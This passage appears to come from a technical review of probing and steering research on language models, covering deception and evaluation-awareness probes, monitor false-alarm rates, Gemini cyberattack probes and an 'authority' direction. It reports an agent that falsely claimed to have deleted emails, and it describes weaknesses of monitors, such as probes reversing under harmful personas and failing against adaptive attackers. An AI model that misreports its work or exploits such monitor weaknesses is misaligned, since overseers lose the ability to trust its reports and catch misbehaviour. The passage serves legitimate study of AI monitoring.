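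But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three small datasets in which truth conflicts with another property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
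- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

They tested eight probes from earlier papers and an adapted version of one of them. The table gives the AUROC of four of these probes and their own new probe for ranking true answers above false ones.

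| What the probe was fitted to | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
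| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Facts, including right answers that break an instruction (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the compliance column, an AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe scored the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful in about 97% of pairs. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test. The exception, which uses the question "Are you being deceptive?" and deliberately reverses the resulting direction, scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 on the persona answers with separate prompts.

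The third probe in the table shows the value of a well-matched contrast set. Its training pairs share a prompt and differ only in the reply. Its AUROC hardly changed when von Klinski and colleagues gave both answers the same persona prompt. It still failed the compliance test, probably because the true replies in its training data were also the ones that followed the prompt.

The new probe's perfect scores on the three small datasets are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from two of these properties, likelihood and compliance. Its AUROC of 0.976 with a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. A similar probe trained without the instruction-breaking answers reached 0.885. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three datasets but had an AUROC of 0.171 with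 the shared persona prompt, so another confound must be involved.

How serious these failures are depends on what the probe is for. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the assistant's usual belief as a lie, even if the model is openly playing a flat-earther, because the user sees the same falsehood either way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to detect an intention to deceive, which a model playing a role may not have. A low AUROC on the persona data is therefore a clear failure for a falsehood detector, but not necessarily for an intention detector. Failure on the compliance test is harder to excuse, because a pair of brackets has nothing to do with falsehood or intention.

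An authority probe could have the same weakness. Official sources often give instructions, so a probe might detect whether the model is following an instruction instead of how much weight it gives the source. A test could include prompts in which a doctor states a fact and a patient gives an instruction.

### Baselines for evaluation awareness

When a probe transfers to new data, the researcher still has to check whether something simpler would have transferred equally well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* makes this comparison for a probe in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts. The probe came from a small set of questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with "yes" and "no" as the contrasting answers. The table gives the results on a separate dataset of test and deployment prompts.

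| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

The table supports the conclusion that length or special characters alone don't explain the result. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the probe detects meaningful features instead of exploiting spurious correlations. A classifier for multiple-choice layout would be a harder baseline, because Devbunova's first probe responded strongly to format. The probe also has an advantage because its layer was chosen from 80 by AUROC on this same dataset.

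The two papers report different results on safety tests. With a threshold from the dataset above, the 2025 probe classified 100% of insider-trading prompts, 94% of sandbagging prompts and 81% of role-playing prompts as tests. The paper takes this as a sign that safety evaluations look artificial to the model. But none of Devbunova's probes, including the one fitted to all four combinations of source and format, classified any of 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests as tests. The models and prompts differ, so both results could be correct. A plausible explanation is that a bare harmful request looks less like a test than an elaborate scenario does. Format, rather than tone, may also matter, since Devbunova's first probe still classified about 0% of ordinary chat messages as tests after they were rewritten in an academic tone.

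*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tests six models on prompts from an honesty benchmark and from real chats. The best layer in each model had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions averaged about 0.5. That average is a weak baseline because it would be 0.5 for any data. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.7, the opposite direction has one of 0.3, and both are equally likely to be drawn. The spread of individual random directions around 0.5 is more informative. The paper reports a narrow spread across ten seeds, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The paper acknowledges that length, topic and style could still explain the result, since the two sources of prompts differ in all three.

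Random directions were more informative in another of the paper's tests, which measured whether a prompt's probe score predicts how much the model's response shows that it suspects a test. The probe's highest rank correlation in any model was 0.188, but a random direction reached 0.134 in the same model. The best random direction did better than the probe in four of the six models.

A probe's scores can also reverse direction on new data. In one of the six, Nemotron3-49B, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 at the middle layers. With its threshold and sign set on mathematics and trivia benchmarks, the probe misclassified most prompts in the honesty benchmark. Flipping the sign afterwards and reporting the result as "separation" would be misleading, because a monitor's sign has to be fixed before it is used on new data.

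### A probe under another persona

A change of persona can alter what a probe's score means, even if the probe still works. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks. They used these choices to estimate how much the model preferred each task, then fitted a linear probe to predict the estimates from the activations. With the model in its default role as an assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.867 with the preferences on new tasks. Leaving whole topics out of the training data lowered the correlation only to 0.834.

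Gilg and colleagues then told the model to play other characters and applied the assistant's probe without refitting it. A positive correlation with a character's preferences would mean little if that character liked the same tasks as the assistant, so they used the correlation between the two sets of preferences as the baseline. For an evil character the baseline was −0.146, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.243 with the character's choices. The probe must therefore respond to something that changes with the persona. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance, but the probe's correlation exceeded the baseline for every character they tested.

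Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than matched harmless ones under the assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil one. With a second probe, applied to a separate embedding model's representation of the same text, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. A monitor that treated low scores as a sign of harm would therefore rank harmful tasks as safer than harmless ones when the model had adopted a harmful persona.

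### High AUROC and few detections

A probe that transfers well may still detect little at a tolerable rate of false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. A language model compared what each agent told the user with the record of its actions, and labelled explicit false claims as falsification. In one case, an agent reported deleting every eligible email thread when it had deleted nothing.

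Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted probes to its activations. On 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts from Gemini agents, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive transcripts at a false positive rate of 2%, but it detected only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

These numbers are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor uses a single strict one. Suppose 2.1% of honest examples score above every deceptive example, and the rest score below every deceptive example. The AUROC is then 0.979, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 2.1% detects no deception.

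The sample is also small. The 18.9% is 7 of 37 transcripts (95% interval about 9% to 34%), and the 56.8% is 21 of 37 (41% to 71%). GLM read text that Gemini had written, so the result shows that another model can represent signs of falsification in a transcript, but it is not direct evidence about Gemini's own activations.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues count detections per transcript but false alarms per turn. A transcript has 16 turns on average, and each can produce a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, an honest 16-turn transcript would contain at least one with probability $1-(1-f)^{16}$, where $f$ is the rate per turn.

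| False positive rate per turn | Falsifying transcripts detected | Honest transcripts with a false alarm, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The true figures are probably lower than those in the last column, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same transcripts. But a user who reads "1%" as the share of honest tasks that trigger an alarm could still be badly wrong. Some detections may also be accidental, because a false alarm on an honest turn counts as a detection if the agent lied elsewhere in the transcript.

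### How many alarms are real

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 turns, of which 10 are deceptive. It detects 90% of the deceptive turns and flags 1% of the others. It then finds 9 real cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of turns is deceptive, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

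$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| Deceptive turns in 100,000 | Real cases detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

The last row resembles the balanced test sets on which researchers usually evaluate probes. The probe looks excellent there and almost useless in the first row, although its detection and false positive rates are the same in both.

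For half the alarms in the first row to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. If a probe raises no false alarms on $n$ independent negative examples, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly $3/n$. To confirm a rate of 0.009%, a researcher would therefore need about 33,000 negatives with no false alarms. With Zhang and colleagues' 295 negatives, a researcher could only show that the rate is below about 1%, even if the probe raised no false alarms.

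Authority claims are probably more common than deception, so a larger share of the alarms should be correct. If 5,000 of 100,000 turns cite an expert, the same monitor raises 4,500 correct alarms and 950 false ones. But the researcher may want to find turns in which the model wrongly defers to the expert. If this happens in only 50 of the 5,000, and the probe flags these at the same rate as the rest, 45 of the 5,450 alarms are useful.

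### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. False alarms are a particular concern in cybersecurity because a request to defend a network can closely resemble a request to attack one.

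They measured false positives separately on harmless prompts unrelated to cyberattacks, on "hard negatives" (harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for attacks) in single messages and longer conversations, and on a random sample of very long prompts from ordinary traffic. They measured misses on attacks of different lengths, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks from automated red teaming. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and every test set differed in kind from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds.

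Long prompts caused the most trouble. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely affects the score of a long document. If ten harmful tokens score 5 and all other tokens score −1, the average is −0.4 in a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.99 in one of 10,000. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the false positive rate would be 0.1% for prompts of 100 tokens and 63% for prompts of 100,000.

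One of Kramár and colleagues' solutions is to average the probe's scores over short windows, ten tokens by default, and take the highest average. Their best probes also use small neural networks and attention weights, so they are not linear. Training directly on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much for similar results.

They also combined the probe with a language model that reads the prompt. The system accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. In one configuration, the language model received 8% of prompts, and the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. A second check can help greatly with rare events. Suppose that, in the example with 10 deceptive turns, a second classifier with the same error rates checked all 1,009 alarms and made its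 mistakes independently of the first. About 8 real cases and 10 false alarms would remain. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because both classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same difficult prompts.

The paper's main comparison combines false positives and misses into one weighted error, with the greatest weight on false alarms for harmless prompts, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate for real traffic. Very different monitors can have the same weighted error. If the weights were 0.8 for false positives and 0.2 for misses, for example, an error of 2% could mean 2.5% false positives and no misses, or no false positives and 10% misses. At Gemini's scale, that difference would determine whether the monitor was usable. Kramár and colleagues also caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

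## Steering along and removing an authority direction

Even a probe that works on new data may read a signal that has no effect on the model's answers. To test for an effect, researchers use the two operations described earlier, steering and projection removal, here with an adjustable strength $\alpha$ for both:

$$h'=h+\alpha s,\qquad h'=h-\alpha\,(s\cdot h)\,s.$$

When removing the direction, $\alpha=1$ deletes the whole component and $\alpha=0.5$ halves it. When steering, the meaning of $\alpha$ depends on the length of the vector. Shih and colleagues add multiples of the raw difference of means, so a strength of 1 matches the average difference between their high- and low-authority prompts, and a strength of 4 is four times that difference. Kumar and Chopra define a vector of length one, which lacks this reference point, so their strengths are hard to compare across layers and models.

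Removal has a similar problem, because it sets the probe score to zero, which may not be the neutral value. Suppose the average score is 20 for neutral prompts and 30 for prompts with a source. Removal then lowers the average for prompts with a source by 30, three times the difference that the source made. Subtracting $(s\cdot h-\bar z_N)\,s$ instead, where $\bar z_N$ is the neutral average, would lower it by only 10.

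Either intervention can change answers for reasons unrelated to authority, so the effect needs several comparisons:

- **A random vector of equal length** shows whether any push of that size changes answers. It is a lenient control, because most random directions are ones along which the activations hardly vary. Shih and colleagues also use a harder one, the difference between two real activations with its authority component removed.
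- **A shuffled-label direction** comes from the same fitting procedure with the labels mixed up, scaled to the same length.
- **A placebo note** has the same length and position as the source's note but claims no authority. The researcher fits a direction to it and steers with that.
- **Several strengths** show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only where the model's text starts to break down.
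- **A direction known to work**, such as one for refusal, rules out a coding error when steering has no effect.

### Adding the direction when nobody endorses an answer

Kumar and Chopra added their authority direction to trivia questions without a source and counted how many answers flipped from correct to wrong. The table shows the flips at the strongest setting for each model, along with those caused by the placebo direction and by a real note in which a verified source endorses the wrong answer.

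| Model | Wrong answers without a note (%) | Flipped by a real note (%) | Flipped by the direction (%) | Flipped by the placebo direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2 | 82.9 | 58.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9 | 65.4 | 32.7 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2 | 82.8 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1 | 44.9 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |

Random unit vectors changed the results by no more than 2 points, and a shuffled-label direction had no effect. Kumar and Chopra describe shuffling only the labels for right and wrong endorsements. Doing only that would leave the direction unchanged because it averages the two groups, so they presumably shuffled the neutral prompts as well.

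These controls show that the direction changes answers and that arbitrary directions don't. Kumar and Chopra also call the direction a cause of the deference, but the steered prompts contain no endorsement, so the model has no authority to defer to. Each question also has only two answers, so changing a correct answer always makes it wrong. A direction that only interfered with the model's recall of facts would therefore cause flips too, and if it reduced the model to guessing, about half the correct answers would flip. More than half of OLMo-3.1's correct answers flipped, but it was wrong on most questions before steering, so many of its correct answers were probably guesses. Counting how often wrong answers become right would help distinguish interference from deference.

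Kumar and Chopra also added the direction during five-round dialogues in which a user keeps repeating a false claim. Among dialogues where the model first rejected the claim, the share in which it later accepted it rose from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. Both increases also appeared when a second language model judged the dialogues, but under that judge the other three models showed almost no increase.

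The GPT-OSS result depends heavily on steering strength. The acceptance rate was 24.5% at a strength of 0.3, below the unsteered rate, but 91% at 0.5. In a dialogue about whether cold wind has a higher pitch than warm wind, the model steered at 0.5 began by explaining the false claim, then fell into repetitive loops. The judge counts a failure to correct the claim as acceptance, so some of the 91% may be broken text rather than agreement.

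### Steering towards a particular answer

An averaged direction can represent "an expert endorses this" but not which answer the expert endorses. This probably explains the apparent conflict with Joswin and colleagues, whose averaged hint direction flipped few answers while a vector computed for each question flipped most of them. At a strength of 1, adding a question's own vector gives

$$h^{\text{no hint}}+\big(h^{\text{physician}}-h^{\text{no hint}}\big)=h^{\text{physician}},$$

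which is simply the activation from the prompt with the hint. It would be surprising if this didn't reproduce many of the flips. Averaging over questions mixes hints for different letters, and the average no longer points to any one of them. The failure of the averaged vector is therefore weak evidence against a shared authority direction. Joswin and colleagues interpret the lost answers as "mechanistic knowledge erasure", but the same result would follow if the vector simply lacked the endorsed letter.

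A fairer test keeps a claim in the prompt and changes only its apparent authority. Shih and colleagues did this with false claims about colours in Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt presented the claim as an unverified rumour, the model followed it 14% of the time. Adding four times the authority vector raised the rate to 76%. When the prompt presented the claim as definite, subtracting three times the vector lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. A random vector of equal length had a much smaller effect.

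Among twelve possible colours, the score of the colour named in the prompt rose most in 76% of examples. A vector that only made the model less accurate would not have this effect. The effect extended beyond the words "definitely" and "rumor". Directions fitted to the credibility of the source, the cited evidence or the degree of consensus also made the model follow claims more often when the prompt used a different kind of authority cue. A direction fitted to the speaker's confidence had little effect.

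Mammen and colleagues instead subtracted their expert-style direction on prompts in which a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer to a medical exam question. In all the models they chart, accuracy moved back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the direction increased the influence of low-status endorsers. The intervention worked best in the middle third of the layers, though they didn't test the layers systematically.

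The paper doesn't describe a random-vector control, and its chart covers only misleading endorsements. A vector that made the model ignore every endorsement would perform equally well on those prompts, but it could lower accuracy when the endorsement is correct. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one of the medical datasets rose by 38 percentage points when the physician endorsed the right answer. A full evaluation would measure how much of that gain remains after the vector is subtracted.

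### Exchanging natural values

Successful steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. For instance, adding a vector four times as large as the natural difference may push later layers into states that no ordinary prompt produces.

Shih and colleagues therefore exchanged values that occur naturally. They took two prompts making the same claim with high and low authority, and gave the low-authority prompt the other's probe score while leaving the rest of its activation alone:

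$$h'_L=h_L+(z_H-z_L)\,s.$$

They also made the reverse exchange, and repeated both at eight layers. Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the rates at which the model follows the claim before the exchange, and $p_{H\leftarrow L}$ and $p_{L\leftarrow H}$ the rates afterwards. Their measure, gap closure, is

$$\frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H}-p_L)+(p_H-p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H-p_L}.$$

Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. The formula adds the effects of two exchanges, so the result would be 200% if each exchange completely reversed the model's behaviour. With rates of 0.90 and 0.14, for example, a closure of 68% means that each exchange moves the rate by about 0.26 on average, or a third of the gap. The result still shows that natural variation along the direction can affect the answer, but Shih and colleagues overstate the effect of a single exchange by about a factor of two when they say that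 this variation reproduces 30% to 68% of the shift.

The evidence that this effect is specific to authority is strong only in Qwen, where the best control direction closed about 10% of the gap. In Llama, the authority directions did only 1.2 times as well as the best control drawn to match the activations' natural variation, and in OLMo their advantage was marginal.

Exchanging more dimensions had a larger effect but failed the specificity test. On 24 new things and their colours, exchanging one dimension moved the rate by 33% of the gap on average, and exchanging four moved it by 84%. Shih and colleagues then built 99 sets of directions from shuffled authority labels. With two dimensions, all 99 matched or beat the real set, and with four, 66 did. The extra dimensions apparently carry much of what makes the model behave differently on different prompts, so copying them can change the answer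 without isolating authority.

A direction can also lose most of its effect on another task. In Qwen, the colour directions closed 8.5% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for directions fitted to those questions. On the colour questions, the material directions closed 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for the colour directions. However, the probe scores transferred well. Shih and colleagues closed 68% of the gap by rescaling scores from the colour prompts and inserting them along the material directions. This suggests that the two tasks use different directions for a similar signal.

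The same issue complicates Shih and colleagues' null result for countries and states. They used directions fitted to the other set of facts and applied them at one layer at a time. The result doesn't show that authority directions have no influence on questions about countries and states, and they acknowledge that they did not test repeated exchanges on those questions.

### Removing source and user directions

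Removing a direction can show whether it matters for a prompt that already contains a source. Kumar and Chopra removed their authority direction from prompts in which a source endorsed the wrong trivia answer. The share of wrong answers fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, and by 16 to 30 percentage points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models. They didn't test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source.

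One experiment tested whether deference to a source differs from agreement with a user by fitting a direction for each and removing each direction from both kinds of prompt. It also removed an assistant direction, the difference between the model's usual persona and role-played characters. The table gives the change in the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
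|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| | user | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each direction matters most for its own kind of endorsement. The pattern is less clear in OLMo-3.1. Removing the user direction affected only user prompts, but removing the source direction lowered agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. OLMo-3.1's source direction seems to include something that both kinds of endorsement depend on.

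The different effects are surprising because the source and user directions are so similar, with cosines from 0.90 to 0.995. But a small angle can matter when the shared component is large. Suppose the source direction is $s=(1,0)$, the user direction is $u=(0.995,0.1)$, and the second coordinate represents who is speaking. Removing $s$ from the activation $(50,0)$ leaves $(0,0)$, while removing $u$ leaves about $(0.5,-5)$, which changes the speaker coordinate as well. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the directions share a large component for the presence of an endorsement and differ in a small part that depends on the speaker. They present this as an interpretation because they didn't remove the shared component separately.

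The OLMo-2 results don't support the distinction. Removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra exclude this model from their causal claim. The result is also unstable. In a separate test on 47 questions with the same kind of note, wrong answers changed by only 0.7 points when they removed the assistant direction at the most effective of three layers, one of which was the layer used in the table.

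Removing the source direction reduced wrong answers when the endorsement appeared outside the original format, in a system message or a retrieved document. The reduction was 20 to 31 points across the four models in the table, again using the best layer in each sweep.

#### Moving the signal from source to user

Removing a direction may disrupt more than the model's response to the speaker, so Kumar and Chopra also tried a gentler intervention, the attribution patch. They subtracted their separate source-versus-user direction at every token of the endorsement to make a source look more like a user, and added it to make a user look more like a source. They fixed the layer and strength before testing on 512 new questions. The effects are in percentage points.

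| Model | Gap between source and user prompts | Source towards user | User towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

Changing the sign reversed the effect in all three models. General damage to the activations would not produce this reversal. The effect in Qwen3.5 also grew steadily with strength, from −2.9 points at a quarter of the chosen strength to −15.1 points at one and a half times that strength. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models distinguish the two kinds of endorsement. Patches at random token positions had almost no effect, but they test the location of the patch rather than its direction. Adding a random vector to the endorsement's tokens would be a useful further control.

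Differences in wording could still explain some of the effect. In one version of the prompts, the user speaks in the first person ("I am an expert") and the source doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that models agree more with first-person opinions than with third-person ones. To avoid this problem, the table uses a version that attributes both claims to "the speaker". The patch closed about 55% of Qwen3.5's gap with either wording, but the "speaker" version also varies the level of expertise.

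#### Persona and tone

Authority might affect answers only because it changes the model's general role as an assistant. To rule this out, Kumar and Chopra subtracted the assistant component from the authority direction. Removing what remained still lowered the rate of wrong answers by 15 to 53 points across two sets of questions in the four responsive models. Removing the assistant direction alone raised the rate by at most about 1 point on the trivia questions.

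Kumar and Chopra repeated the check with the source direction. In Qwen3.5, removing the full direction left 13.9% of answers wrong, and subtracting the assistant component from the direction before removing it left 21.3% wrong. They conclude that the persona explains a small part of the effect. However, the source and assistant directions had a cosine of only 0.005 in their main experiment. Subtracting such a small component would rotate the source direction by about 0.3 degrees, which seems too little to change the outcome by 7 points. Variation between runs may be the more likely reason.

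Emotional tone is also an unlikely explanation. Removing the directions for pleasantness and emotional intensity left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged, while removing the part of the authority direction outside them lowered it by 35 to 72 points. Neither this experiment nor the cosine comparison tested for a confident tone.

#### A rival method and the strongest setting

Kumar and Chopra compared these results with contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method, using a direction fitted to examples of sycophancy. Steering with this direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 3 to 17 points. They conclude that controlling deference to sources requires a direction fitted to sources. But the sycophancy direction reduced agreement with users by less than 3 points, so the intervention may simply have been weak on these prompts.

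The reported intervals don't account for choosing the strongest setting in each sweep, and the chosen settings don't always give the largest effect. At layer 16 of GPT-OSS, removing the authority direction lowered the share of wrong trivia answers from 59.9% to 44.0%. In the tone experiment, an almost identical removal at layer 18 lowered it from 57.0% to 5.0%. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, GPT-OSS still gave 73% wrong answers after the removal in the main experiment, but only 6% in a separate stored comparison. These discrepancies are larger than any of the reported intervals, so the evidence that there is an effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

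Some apparent recoveries are also questionable. After removal, OLMo-3.1 stated that Barack Obama was born in 1959 but then added a marker with the correct answer, 1961. The scoring program counted this as correct. Kumar and Chopra point out the problem but don't say how many such cases there were.

Removing the direction caused no measured loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics tests. The tests used only 300 and 200 questions per model, so the intervals still include losses of roughly 6 to 14 points.

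### Signals that don't control behaviour

Gemma-4 depends on sources as much as the other models do. A wrong endorsement flipped 476 of its 757 correct answers. But neither steering along the authority direction nor removing it had a reliable effect. Most of the flips from steering disappeared in a rerun, and adding the direction at four layers at once flipped only 1.9% of answers. Removing half the component along the direction lowered the share of wrong answers from 58.7% to 55.8%, but removing all of it left the share at 58.6%.

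Kumar and Chopra think the direction merely tracks the endorsement, and as support they report that its scores rose in the same order as the endorsement's strength. This is weak evidence if it rests on the four wordings they list, because four scores would fall in the right order by chance one time in 24. A classifier trained at the selected position had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60 in separating neutral prompts from prompts containing a wrong endorsement, and the best position varied across parts of the data. The direction may therefore be a poor detector as well as a poor means of control. Gemma-4 could represent authority along several directions or non-linearly, which these tests would miss.

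#### Failures in medical reasoning

In a May 2026 study of reasoning errors rather than authority, Liu found a similar gap between reading and steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe distinguished failures in long chains of reasoning from other errors with an AUROC of 0.672 and 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points above the 66.7% achieved by always choosing the more common class.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 medical exam questions, varying the layer, strength and type of vector. None reliably improved accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.8 to 2.4). In three configurations that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of answers, but the corrections didn't outweigh the new errors. Adding the direction that correct answers share should have raised accuracy if it controlled correctness, but it lowered accuracy by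 12.1 points.

Removing the failure direction also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the failure direction overlaps with computations the model needs for the task. It could also be part of correct reasoning, and Liu accepts that the data are consistent with both explanations. With only ten random directions for comparison, an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/11.

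As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer refusal. This worked, so the null results are unlikely to come from a broken implementation. A small neural network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so a more flexible intervention than a fixed vector may correct some of the failures.

#### A role title and its effect

The part of a prompt that a probe detects most strongly may have little effect on behaviour. The table lists all five steps of the authority prompt that bigsnarfdude tested in April 2026.

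| Step | Share of probe signal (%) | Share of behavioural shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare role ("You are Alex, a senior infrastructure AI") | 70 | 22 |
| 2. | 12 | 31 |
| 3. | 10 | 28 |
| 4. | 5 | 12 |
| 5. Full prompt | 3 | 7 |

Steps 2 to 4 add differences in status, urgency and commands, which together account for 71% of the behavioural shift but only 27% of the probe signal. A researcher who chose a direction by signal strength would mostly be studying the role title. The post gives these shares without the total change or any uncertainty intervals. Most of bigsnarfdude's authority removals hardly changed compliance, so the behavioural shares may be fractions of a very small effect. bigsnarfdude had not yet finished a planned replication with sycophancy prompts, and notes that the role title is a serious confound for authority in particular.

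bigsnarfdude's revised rule, described earlier, combines a minimum effect of 0.02 with a distance of more than six standard deviations from the effects of random directions, now at least five of them. It also requires that, at the same strength, adding the direction to neutral prompts changes the probability of compliance by at least 0.02 in the opposite direction.

The rule uses only steering strengths at which random directions shift behaviour by an average of 3 points or less. Both authority results that bigsnarfdude retested failed because their effects were too small. A direction for whether the model is being evaluated did pass, with a change of −0.109 on 200 items.

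The minimum effect and the test in both directions are sensible additions, and the authority studies above would be easier to compare if they all used them. However, five random directions are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. A result that appears to be six standard deviations from the average could be anywhere from about two to ten true standard deviations away, using a 95% interval.

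## Whether removing a direction removes the information

Deleting a concept's direction may leave the same information along other directions, and it can also damage information unrelated to the concept. Researchers often use such deletions to test whether a model needs a concept, concluding that it does if the model's answers change and that it doesn't if they stay the same. Both conclusions assume that the deletion made the concept unavailable to the model.

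### Readable but unnecessary information

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a successful probe isn't enough to show that a network uses a property for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this data, so it can't help with the task. Yet a probe on the sentence vectors of one network trained on this data distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy. A probe on a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs reached 82.9%.

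Most of this information came from the networks' initial pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Ravichander and colleagues also gave a network an artificial task, which was to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, and probes could detect whether a string contained it.

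Ravichander and colleagues suggest suppressing a property to see whether a network needs it. They consider the test informative only if accuracy doesn't fall, which shows that the network doesn't need the property. A fall in accuracy is inconclusive in their view, because the suppression may have damaged something else.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure and applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

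1. Fit a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Subtract the part of every activation that lies along the probe's directions.
3. Fit a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Run the model with all the collected directions removed, and measure how its predictions change.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions.

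Steps 1 to 4 are iterative nullspace projection. Each round projects the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its output. Step 6 is necessary because removing many directions harms a model regardless of what they represent. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal (%) | Words predicted after random removal (%) |
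|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
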